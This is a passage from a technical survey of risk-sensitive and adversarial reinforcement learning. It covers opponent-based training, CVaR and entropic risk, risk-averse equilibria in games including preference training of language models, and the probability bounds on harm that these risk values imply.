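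Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, weaken the opponent according to the agent's situation instead. In their method, RACER, a function $R(s)$ rises when a simulated robot is close to falling, for example when its torso is low, and the opponent's reward is

$$r_{\text{opponent}}=-\big(r_{\text{agent}}+R(s)\big).$$

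The opponent therefore loses reward when the agent is in a dangerous state, which gives it reason to ease off there. On a walking task, this gave higher returns than having the opponent ignore the danger or attack harder in response to it. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate each action's value, because the algorithm always uses the lower estimate, so large disagreements make it too pessimistic.

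Wu and colleagues use the term "risk-sensitive" in a different sense. $R(s)$ depends on thresholds for posture and speed, and the agent's objective isn't CVaR, entropic risk or any other risk measure of its return, so a designer can't read a level of caution from the objective.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new opponent against it. The average returns over five seeds, with standard deviations, were:

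| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| MixedNE-LD (adds noise to the updates) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT (strengthens the opponent on a set schedule) | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL (quantal response equilibrium) | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
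| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |
| Soft actor-critic, trained and tested without an opponent | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead is tiny on Cartpole-Balance and much smaller than the spread between seeds on Hopper-Stand. Two of RARL's successors did worse than RARL itself, which dates from 2017, on all four tasks, so the field's progress on stability has been uneven. The last row doesn't show what adversarial training adds, because that agent never faced an opponent. A separate test gives better evidence. Wu and colleagues changed masses and friction, used no opponent, and found that RACER kept higher average returns than all five other methods, including plain soft actor-critic.

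Training a new opponent against a frozen agent is a sensible test, and *UACER* (2025) uses it too. The test estimates $\min_\nu J(\pi',\nu)$, the only part of an ε-equilibrium that matters for the agent's guarantee. But the estimate is too optimistic if the new opponent misses the worst attack. *UACER* also measures the stability of training by the average percentage drop in performance from one evaluation to the next, which is useful for an agent that has to keep working as it learns.

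RARL is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes alternating PPO training for small aircraft. It explains that an opponent is useful because a policy trained with random disturbances often needs large amounts of data to become robust.

### Training without an opponent

An agent can also learn CVaR from its own bad episodes. The supremum formula for CVaR gives a policy gradient directly. With $z$ held at the value-at-risk and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the product of the agent's action probabilities in episode τ,

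$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(z-Z,0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

A direct CVaR gradient makes the actions in the agent's worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return falls below $z$. The risk it reduces includes the agent's own random choices, so it targets the true CVaR even for a randomised policy. However, it learns only from the worst episodes, so it wastes most of the data. ACReL updates its networks every 10,000 steps, which is at least 250 episodes of the lava game. At α = 0.01, a direct gradient would learn from two or three of them. A good opponent makes bad episodes common, so the agent can learn from nearly all of its data.

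To gain this advantage, ACReL needs a simulator that gives the probability of each next state and lets the opponent change it. RARL needs only a simulator that can apply forces. Distributional and direct-gradient methods need neither kind of simulator and can learn from ordinary experience. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns a robust policy offline, without trying actions during training.

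The methods would also learn different policies with perfect training. IQN-CVaR applies the same α to the remaining return in every state, so at α = 0.65 it behaves like the re-planning agent in the earlier example and would take the lottery on arrival. ACReL's game leads to the safe action there, which is the best plan for the whole episode. Godbout and colleagues are therefore right that distributional methods lack a guarantee for static CVaR, and more data would not provide one.

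Direct gradient methods generally guarantee only a local optimum, but in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove global convergence from sampled trajectories for linear systems with exponential quadratic costs. When risk is applied at each step, an equivalence with a robust problem can be used to derive a policy gradient, as Zhang, Hu and Li (2024) do in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*. The game can therefore help with the mathematics even if nobody trains an opponent.

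Evidence on performance is thin. On one small grid, ACReL had 4 counted failures out of 30 and IQN-CVaR had 14, but each ACReL run took about three hours, compared with one for IQN-CVaR. Doubling IQN-CVaR's training reduced its failures to 7 and should still have taken less time than ACReL. Godbout and colleagues did not test a direct CVaR gradient, which they describe as limited to small problems. They also compared paths on the grid instead of CVaR scores. They could have estimated those scores without an opponent, because they ran the trained ACReL policies for 300,000 episodes, and the worst 1% of those is 3,000 episodes.

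## Games among several risk-averse agents

In the previous sections, the opponent was either imaginary or a network trained to stand in for bad luck, but in traffic and markets the other players are real, with their own interests, and may also dislike risk. A cautious agent has to guard against uncertainty about what they will do as well as against chance, and its caution changes what is best for them.

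### A stag hunt

Two hunters choose simultaneously whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, hunting stag yields $4p$ on average, compared with 3 for hare, so a risk-neutral hunter chooses stag if $p$ is at least 0.75.

Now let the hunter use CVaR at α = 0.5. If $p$ is above one half, the worst half of the outcomes contains all the failures, with probability $1-p$, and successes with probability $p-0.5$. The stag therefore scores

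$$\frac{4(p-0.5)}{0.5}=8p-4,$$

which reaches 3 at $p=0.875$. The threshold for entropic risk at β = 1 is about 0.97.

At every α, it is still an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, because a hunter who is certain of the other's choice faces no risk. But the CVaR hunter needs more trust to hunt stag, since it tolerates only a 12.5% chance that the other will hunt hare, compared with 25% for a risk-neutral hunter.

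Suppose each hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability 0.8. Two risk-neutral hunters both hunt stag and get 4 each, while two CVaR hunters both hunt hare and get 3 each. If only one of them is cautious, that hunter gets 3, as he would whatever the other did, but the other gets nothing because he is left to hunt stag alone.

Caution makes the pair safer only if the doubt is justified. In the example it wasn't, so mutual caution lowered the pair's return by 2 and prevented no harm. Suppose instead that a hunter who sets out for the stag gets distracted by a hare with probability 0.2. If both set out for the stag, one of them goes hungry in 32% of hunts, and the pair earns 6.32 on average. If both go for hares, nobody goes hungry and the pair earns 6, only 0.32 less.

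Noorani and Baras trained two agents with an exponential criterion in a repeated stag hunt, and the agents learned to coordinate on the outcome best for both, according to a review by Ghaemi and colleagues. In a single round, only a risk-seeking criterion would make this coordination easier. At β = −1, for example, the threshold drops to about 0.36, so the hunters cooperate more readily but also go hungry more often if the partner is unreliable. The same review cites an experiment with networked agents in which greater loss aversion made agents more likely to isolate themselves, as hunters do when they settle for hares.

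### Whose randomness counts

A risk-averse equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, when each evaluates payoffs with a risk measure. If players randomise, the definition has to say which randomness the measure covers. Let a player choose action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ while the other's action $b$ is random, and let $R(a,b)$ be the player's payoff. There are three common choices:

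- *All play.* The player applies ρ to $R(a,b)$ with both actions random, so it also dislikes the randomness of its own dice.
- *The other's play, given one's own action.* The player scores each of its actions by applying ρ to the other's play, then averages: $\sum_a\pi(a)\,\rho\big(R(a,b)\big)$. Mazumdar and colleagues call this action-dependent risk aversion.
- *The other's play, after averaging over one's own.* The player averages over its own actions first and then applies the measure: $\rho\big(\sum_a\pi(a)R(a,b)\big)$. Mazumdar and colleagues call this aggregate risk aversion.

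The two-by-two table from the first section shows how much the choice matters. Row gets 4 or 1 from Top and 2 or 3 from Bottom, depending on whether Column plays Left or Right, and Column loses what Row gets. In this example, both players use CVaR at α = 0.5.

If the measure covers all play, this game has no equilibrium. Mixing actions never gives a better CVaR than the best of those actions alone, and in this game it always gives a worse one, so neither player randomises. Column then answers Top with Right, Row answers Right with Bottom, Column answers Bottom with Left, and Row answers Left with Top, which restarts the cycle. Mazumdar and colleagues credit Fiat and Papadimitriou with showing in 2010 that such games may lack an equilibrium, and that deciding whether one exists can be NP-complete.

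Under action-dependent risk aversion, the game has an equilibrium in which Row plays Top with probability 1/4 and Column plays Left with probability 2/3. Column's mix gives both of Row's actions a score of 2, and Row's mix gives both of Column's actions a score of −3, so neither player can gain by changing its mix. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under both action-dependent and aggregate risk aversion when the risk measures are convex and their penalty on the imagined adversary is continuous.

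With aggregate risk aversion, Row can hedge by playing Top with probability 1/4, which averages 2.5 against either column. Row's score is therefore also 2.5, and the equilibrium is the risk-neutral one. For any given strategy, the imagined adversary in the aggregate version is weaker than the action-dependent one, because it must pick a single distribution for all of the player's actions rather than a separate one for each. Mazumdar and colleagues nevertheless describe the aggregate version as more conservative.

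The aggregate score also omits a risk that Row bears. In one round out of eight, Row's coin selects Top, Column's selects Right, and Row gets 1. A designer who wants to limit bad outcomes would usually want to count those rounds, but counting them can eliminate the equilibrium. Entropic risk avoids this problem. Maximising it is the same as maximising the expected value of $-e^{-\beta Z}$, which is an average over all the randomness, so Nash's existence theorem applies even when players dislike their own randomness.

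### Why a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

In the action-dependent equilibrium, Row wins 2.5 on average and Column loses 2.5. But Row's score is 2 and Column's is −3, so the scores sum to −1. Row would accept any sure payment above 2 instead of playing, and Column would pay any amount below 3 to avoid playing. If Column paid Row 2.5 instead, both would be better off, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

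The same thing can happen with aggregate risk aversion. In an example from Mazumdar and colleagues, Row and Column each pick one of two actions, Row wins 1 from Column if the actions match, and both players use entropic risk. Suppose Row has β = 10 and Column picks the first action 25% of the time. If Row goes from picking that action 20% of the time to 40%, its average winnings fall from 0.65 to 0.55, which makes Column better off. But Row's score rises from about 0.34 to 0.50, because its winnings now depend less on what Column does.

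This matters for safety because a saddle-point strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees a player at least the value of the game, however the other player behaves. An equilibrium strategy in a general game has no such guarantee, and may do badly if the other player deviates from the equilibrium. Equilibria of general games are also much harder to compute.

### Exponential utility with opposed interests

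A modeller can keep a game zero-sum by defining one player's utility as minus the other's. *Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2016) does this for players who move through a set of states and collect rewards over time. One player maximises the entropic risk of the total reward and the other minimises the same quantity. If the first player is risk-averse, the second is equally risk-seeking about its own winnings. Bäuerle and Rieder note that the second player is often interpreted as nature working against the first, which fits the model better than a contest between two risk-averse players.

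In this setting, the theory is nearly as complete as for a single agent. Without discounting, the value of the game satisfies a Shapley equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for two players who act simultaneously:

$$V_t(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu,\;b\sim\nu,\;s'}\Big[e^{-\beta\left(r(s,a,b)+V_{t+1}(s')\right)}\Big].$$

Here μ and ν are the players' probabilities over their actions in state $s$. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the value exists and both players have optimal strategies if rewards are bounded, the action sets are compact, and rewards and transitions vary continuously. Any game with bounded rewards, countably many states and finitely many actions in each state meets these conditions.

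The proof relies on the expectation inside the logarithm being linear in each player's probabilities once the factor $e^{-\beta r}$ is absorbed into the transition weights. The classical minimax theorem then applies, so there is no saddle-point gap. CVaR lacks this linearity. In the two-by-two table at β = 1, the cautious player plays Top about 20% of the time instead of 25%, its opponent plays Left 73% of the time instead of 50%, and the value falls from 2.5 to about 2.19.

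With discounting, the optimal strategies change over time, as they do for a single agent, but the players need to know only the current state and time. For the long-run average reward, Bäuerle and Rieder also find optimal strategies that don't change over time, but only for small β and under conditions that keep the system from drifting away or getting stuck.

Ghaemi and colleagues review two relevant results. Başar showed that certain risk-sensitive zero-sum games between two players in continuous time are equivalent to risk-neutral games among three, so an imagined opponent can represent risk sensitivity even in a game that already has a real opponent. Baier and colleagues studied turn-based games. With exponential utility, both players have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness, whereas with variance or CVaR, optimal strategies need both.

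### Making equilibria computable

For two players with arbitrary payoffs, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. No known algorithm always finishes in time polynomial in the size of the game, and computer scientists generally expect that none exists. Risk aversion alone doesn't remove this difficulty, so Mazumdar and colleagues add bounded rationality, using the noisy quantal responses described earlier. They model this noise as a bonus for spreading one's choices, with weight ε, where ε = 0 would mean perfect optimisation. An equilibrium among such players is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE).

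To compute one, Mazumdar and colleagues give every player an imagined adversary, which replaces the other players' strategies with worse ones for that player and incurs a penalty for the change. The player's payoff then depends directly only on its own strategy and its adversary's, and the adversary loses whatever the player wins. When we add up the losses of all the players and adversaries, the payoffs cancel, leaving only the terms for noise and risk aversion, which are the same in every game.

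If the noise terms are large enough, the enlarged game behaves like a zero-sum one. For two players with entropic risk and one particular kind of noise (a log-barrier bonus), the condition is

$$\beta_1\varepsilon_1\cdot\beta_2\varepsilon_2\;\ge\;1 .$$

The players can then find an RQE by no-regret learning, in which each player does at least as well over time as with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In general, such learning leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play that may require coordination or include actions that are never sensible. Under the condition above, the players' average strategies in such a pattern form an RQE. The same inequality is enough when the risk measure is based on reverse KL divergence and the noise is logit, the most common model of quantal response. With more than two players, each player's noise must outweigh a sum of terms for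 all the others, so the requirement gets stricter as the number of players grows.

The condition doesn't include the payoffs, partly because rescaling them leaves the product βε unchanged. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes a player ten times as sensitive to risk and its noise a tenth as important.

When the condition holds, an equilibrium is easy to compute, but it can be a poor one for the group. The condition requires a player that rarely makes mistakes (small ε) to be extremely cautious (large β), and a mildly cautious player to be very noisy. In the stag hunt, noise makes each hunter an unreliable partner and risk aversion makes the other unwilling to accept that, so both hunt stag less. With aggregate risk aversion and β = ε = 1 for both hunters, each hunts stag about 26% of the time and earns about 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from always hunting hare. For two identical hunters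 with entropic risk and log-barrier noise, no setting that meets the condition has a symmetric equilibrium in which they hunt stag at least half the time.

Mazumdar and colleagues extend the method to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. The algorithm starts at the last step, solves a risk-averse matrix game in each state, and works backwards. Players apply risk measures to both the other players' actions and the transitions at every step, so the risk is nested, which makes them more cautious. If the players don't know the environment, they can estimate it from a simulator, but they must sample every combination of actions in every state. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million combinations in each state.

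### Laboratory games and a cliff

Mazumdar and colleagues compared their equilibria with human play in 13 two-player games from earlier laboratory experiments, all versions of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. For each game, they found values of β and ε, within the region where the equilibrium is computable, that reproduced people's average strategies to within 1%. This fit is weak evidence that people reason the way the model describes, because each game supplies only two numbers to match, one per player, and the model has four parameters.

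The other experiment put two agents on a six-by-six grid with a cliff. Falling had a penalty of 2, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 when the agents were within one cell of each other, so it was dangerous for them to be close together. With one choice of parameters, the second agent kept away from the first and never reached its goal. With another, both agents reached their goals by a riskier route, and one waited in a corner until the other had passed.

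These patterns are sensible, but Mazumdar and colleagues show them only as drawings of the learned paths. They don't report how often the agents fell or how much reward they earned, so the experiment didn't test safety or return. The agent that never reached its goal also shows that caution about other players can make an agent fail at its task.

### What is established and what is rare

Ghaemi and colleagues searched the literature in May 2024 and kept 59 studies of games in which at least one real player is sensitive to risk. They excluded 67 others, many of which used zero-sum games only to describe a single risk-sensitive agent. Exponential utility is the most common risk measure in the 59 studies, and most of the work on it is theoretical. The best-established results are proofs that values and equilibria exist. These proofs cover discrete and continuous time, discounted and average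 rewards, and zero-sum and nonzero-sum games.

CVaR is the second most common measure, and most work on it is applied. Other measures are rare. The review covers three studies of coherent measures in general, two of variance, and four of cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people overweight small probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Learning algorithms with convergence proofs for these measures are rarer still. For coherent measures, Huang and colleagues developed a centralised form of Q-learning that provably converges to a risk-sensitive Markov perfect equilibrium in games with finitely many states and actions.

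Many of the CVaR applications concern energy, and the risk is usually financial loss or a shortage. One group modelled microgrids bidding in a market, using real Australian data. Their method lowered the risk of failing to meet demand and improved each microgrid's economic result, compared with strategies that ignored uncertainty. Another group's work is closer to physical safety. They applied CVaR to the charging costs of electric vehicles to reduce overloading of a transformer, and ran simulations with data from a taxi fleet.

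Driving is the application in which other players' behaviour most obviously causes harm. Wang and colleagues, whose work the review covers, gave each vehicle an exponential cost. Their algorithm repeatedly approximates the vehicles' motion as linear and their costs as quadratic, then solves for a Nash equilibrium in which each vehicle reacts to the current state. Ghaemi and colleagues report that the risk-sensitive equilibria led to safer driving in several scenarios, which is evidence about behaviour as well as return. However, the vehicles in such a test all follow the computed equilibrium, and human drivers on a real road may not. A cautious car that brakes for a risk its neighbours don't expect fails to coordinate with them, like a hunter who turns to hares while the other goes for the stag.

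### Preference games for language models

Recent work uses these equilibria to train language models. Developers often train a model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Nash learning from human feedback treats this training as a game between two models. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. A penalty keeps both models close to a reference model. The two payoffs sum to one, so the game is constant-sum, which is strategically the same as zero-sum.

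Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, criticize this objective for measuring only the average. Suppose response A beats each response the other model might give with probability 0.6. Response B beats each of four fifths of them with probability 0.75 and always loses to the rest. Both win 60% of the time on average. With CVaR at α = 0.25 over the other model's responses, A still scores 0.6 but B scores only 0.15.

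Horwitz and colleagues show that developers can find the equilibrium by training a single model against itself, even though risk-averse scores need not sum to one. Adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its risk-averse score, and what one model loses differs from what it wins only by such a constant. If both models use the same risk measure, they therefore rank all responses the same way against the same opponent, and the equilibrium is symmetric. Training one model instead of two saves a lot of memory, since such models have billions of parameters. Training converges quickly if the penalty for leaving the reference model is large enough compared with the distortion the risk measure introduces.

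(The paper's definition of a risk measure mixes two sign conventions. It requires the score to fall as outcomes improve and also to rise when someone adds a constant to them, and no measure can do both. The paper's worked example uses the lower tail of the payoffs, which is the cautious reading used here. The argument for self-play needs only the rule about constants.)

Estimating a risk measure from a few samples also produces a systematic error that more training doesn't remove. Horwitz and colleagues add a second, faster learning process that tracks the error and subtracts it. In a small synthetic game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the final squared error about fiftyfold. With several hundred samples the advantage disappeared.

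For the main experiments, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses labeled for preference and harmfulness. A language model judged which response was better, and a separate cost model judged which was safer. A model scored a combined win only if its response was both preferred and safer. The opponents were three unrelated models and five versions of the starting model that differed in how randomly they chose words. They tested on random prompts, prompts where preference and safety conflict, and prompts associated with severe or mild safety violations.

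The table gives the combined win rate, in per cent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts. All five models used the same preference-training loss and differed only in how they treated risk.

| Training objective | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, parameter 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
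| Entropic, parameter 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Only one of the four risk-averse settings in the table supports Horwitz and colleagues' claim that risk-trained models do better in the tail without losing average performance, though they call the evidence "unambiguous." The other three improve on random and conflicting prompts but fall slightly below the average-payoff model on both groups of prompts with safety violations, where caution should matter most. Each figure comes from 100 samples, so the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen, and most of the differences are smaller than the stated margins.

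Results were more favourable for a second set of models, trained with a simpler update rule. The entropic version had the best average over the worst quarter of prompts in three of the four groups. Its safety win rate on random prompts was one to three percentage points higher than the risk-neutral version's, with no loss in preference. The quality of its responses also varied less between samples.

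These experiments tested safety only by comparison. A response won if the cost model rated it less harmful than the opponent's, and some opponents were close to producing nonsense. A model could win most of these comparisons and still give dangerous advice unacceptably often. The risk measure in the game also covers a different tail from the one that motivates the paper, which opens with reports of chatbots that coached teenagers towards suicide and drew adults with no history of mental illness into delusions. In the main experiments, the measure guards against the other model's strongest answers to a prompt, but a response can beat all of those and still harm a vulnerable user. The framework also allows risk measures over prompts or groups of people, which come closer to that concern. Horwitz and colleagues tried a version that gave more weight to the groups of training prompts with the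 worst results, but it did slightly worse on random prompts than the models that were risk-averse about their opponent.

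## What a risk-sensitive policy guarantees about harm

The language-model experiments compared responses with each other, so they do not tell us how often a model would do harm. An operator who has to approve a robot or a treatment plan needs an absolute statement, such as a limit on the probability of serious harm. A risk value can provide one. Harm is easier to count as a cost, so higher numbers are now worse. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. CVaR at level α becomes the average over the highest fraction α of costs, and entropic risk becomes

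$$\rho=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta C}\big],$$

where a positive β still means caution.

### From a risk value to a probability

If the CVaR of the cost at level α is at most $d$, the cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb P[C>d]\le\alpha.$$

If the probability of a cost above $d$ were higher than α, the worst fraction α of episodes would all have costs above $d$, so their average would be too. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a four-legged robot with CVaR and give the version for rewards. They write that if the CVaR is at least zero, the return is at or below zero with probability at most α. This should read "below zero", because a return that is always exactly zero also has a CVaR of zero.

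When costs cannot be negative, larger harms have a lower maximum probability. For any $k$ above 1, the cost reaches $k$ times $d$ with probability at most $\alpha/k$. For example, if a robot's repair costs have a CVaR of \$1,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$, they exceed \$1,000 in at most 1% of episodes and reach \$10,000 in at most 0.1%.

A policy that keeps CVaR at or below $d$ also keeps the probability of exceeding $d$ at or below α. But a policy can meet that probability limit and still have a huge CVaR, because the rare costs above $d$ can be of any size. The CVaR limit is therefore stricter, and may rule out policies that an operator would accept.

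For entropic risk, the bound comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches $x$ with probability at most its average divided by $x$. Applied to $e^{\beta C}$, it gives

$$\mathbb P[C\ge d]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E[e^{\beta C}]}{e^{\beta d}}=e^{-\beta(d-\rho)}.$$

This bound is uninformative when $d$ is at or below $\rho$, but it falls exponentially as $d$ rises above $\rho$. With β = 0.001 per dollar and an entropic risk of \$1,000, repair costs reach \$10,000 with probability at most $e^{-9}$, about one in eight thousand.

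### A catastrophe with probability p

Suppose the only possible harm is a catastrophe of size 1 that occurs with probability $p$. The CVaR of the harm is then the smaller of 1 and $p/\alpha$. The entropic risk is $\frac1\beta\log(1-p+pe^{\beta})$, which gives an upper bound of $p+(1-p)e^{-\beta}$ on the probability of catastrophe.

| True probability | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Entropic risk at β = 10 | Entropic limit on the probability |
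|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00015 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.00105 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.01004 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.10004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.50002 |

At $p=0.001$, the CVaR of 0.1 implies that the probability of failure is at most 0.001, which is its true value. But every probability of 0.01 or more gives a CVaR of 1, so a policy that fails in half of all episodes scores the same as one that fails in one out of a hundred. To compare policies that fail in more than one in a hundred episodes, we need a larger α.

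Entropic risk distinguishes all five policies, but its upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe is useful only if β is large enough. At β = 1, the bound for $p=0.001$ is 0.37. To show that a catastrophe of cost 1 has a probability of about one in a thousand, β has to be around 7 or more.

### Bad luck and a wrong model

The third bound concerns the average cost when the model is wrong. If the true model is one that the CVaR opponent may choose, the average cost under it can't exceed the risk value. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its training method on this property.

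In the catastrophe example with $p=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the CVaR of 0.1 is the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes if the model is right. It is also an upper bound on the average cost over all episodes if the true chance of catastrophe is at most 100 times the model's estimate.

The same α cannot fully cover both bad luck and model error, because the adjustments for them multiply. If real episodes may be up to ten times as likely as they are under the model, an α of 0.01 guarantees only that the probability of exceeding $d$ is at most 10%. A single cap also allows the same relative error for every episode, although some transitions are measured much better than others. Ni proposes a measure called NCVaR for uncertainty that varies with the state and action.

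With entropic risk, the bound covers any true model $Q$ but gets weaker as $Q$ moves away from the designer's model $P$:

$$\mathbb E_Q[C]\le\rho+\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Noorani combines this with Markov's inequality to limit the probability of a bad result under changed dynamics. For non-negative costs and a KL divergence of at most ε, the result is

$$\mathbb P_Q[C\ge d]\le\frac{\rho+\varepsilon/\beta}{d}.$$

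Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 under the model but 0.01 in reality, a KL divergence of about 0.014. At β = 2.3, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is 0.010, almost exactly the true value. At β = 10 it is 0.315, although the policy and the error are the same. A larger β gives better protection against large errors but a looser bound for small ones. The divergence also adds up over the steps of an episode, so small errors at each step can make the bound useless if the episode is long.

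### Events missing from the model

The opponent can't add events to the model, so the CVaR bounds don't cover events the model gives probability zero. For entropic risk, if the true model allows such an event, its KL divergence from the model is infinite, which makes the bound infinite too.

Noorani trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart, then tested them with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. The standard simulation of this task has no randomness in its physics, so a pole of a different length moves in ways that have zero probability under the training model. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, and Noorani's theorem gives no guarantee even for these simple tests.

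A designer can add suspected failures to the model. If the designer gives a collapsed bridge a probability of 0.001, a CVaR opponent at α = 0.01 can raise it to 0.1. This works only for failures that someone has thought of. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* addresses a related problem in offline learning, where a policy may exploit parts of a learned model that the data do not cover. One of its methods uses risk aversion to discourage this, so the designer does not need to list what might go wrong in those parts.

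Adding noise can also make the divergence finite. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) considers an attacker who shifts the agent's observations but not the true state or the dynamics. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation before acting, so any noisy observation is possible with or without an attack. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the attacker's shifts have a total Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$ over the episode, the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

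Li and colleagues use a broader family of divergences and compute a guaranteed lower bound on the exponential utility of reward by convex optimisation. They tested this on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Risk-averse training generally raised the guaranteed bound, especially for larger attacks, but too much risk aversion lowered it again. They also found that the β used for training need not match the β used for evaluation. Their guarantee covers corrupted observations, so it does not apply to a robot whose environment has changed.

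### Too few bad episodes

All these bounds apply to a policy's true risk value, but engineers have only an estimate. At α = 0.01, the estimated CVaR from a test of 10,000 episodes depends on only the worst 100. If the true probability of catastrophe is 0.001, about ten of those contain a catastrophe, give or take three, so the estimate is typically between 0.07 and 0.13. If the probability is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the test contains no catastrophe and the estimated CVaR is zero, although the true value is 0.01.

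Engineers can report an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate. If 10,000 new episodes contain no catastrophe, the probability is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and the CVaR is below 0.03. The episodes must be new because training favours policies that did well by chance in the training data.

When harm comes in degrees, a limit that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs far more data. For any number $w$ fixed in advance,

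$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le w+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-w,0)\big].$$

The expectation is an ordinary average, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound its estimation error, but dividing by α magnifies that error. For costs between 0 and 1 and $w=0$, 10,000 episodes give an error margin of 1.2 at α = 0.01, which is more than the largest possible cost. Reducing the margin to 0.1 requires about 1.5 million episodes. Inequalities that account for variance give smaller margins when harm is rare.

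Training updates often use much less data than this. In its experiments, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) updates the policy after every 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 only two are in the tail. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, prefer entropic risk partly because it uses all the data. But one rare catastrophe can dominate the estimate. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* acknowledges that even its stabilised updates may not be stable in every setting.

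### When caution stops learning

The catastrophe example also shows why a very cautious agent may fail to learn. At α = 0.01, reducing the failure rate from 50% to 5% leaves the CVaR at 1, so the agent gets no credit for the improvement. An untrained robot may fall in almost every episode, and CVaR training uses only the worst episodes, so the robot learns nothing from the few in which it stays upright.

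*Return Capping* (2025) reviews two remedies. Greenberg and colleagues start with a risk-neutral objective and gradually raise its level of risk aversion to the target. Luo and colleagues mix a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one, but according to *Return Capping*, this helps most when the two policies agree in large parts of the environment, which they don't always do.

Zeng and Dixit instead maximise the average return and add a penalty when CVaR falls below a target, so the agent still learns from good episodes. At α = 0.25 their robot learned more slowly at first than one trained with ordinary PPO, but ended with similar returns. Agents trained with two other methods, which directly maximised CVaR, learned less from good episodes.

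Zeng and Dixit's target is a moving average of the current value-at-risk, which is never below the current CVaR. The target therefore keeps rising as the policy improves, and the penalty stays active. This helps training, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed limit on the finished policy's bad outcomes. An operator who wants such a limit has to measure the policy's CVaR after training.

### Tests under changed dynamics

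The shifted-obstacle test of Chow and colleagues clearly favoured caution, but more recent results are less one-sided.

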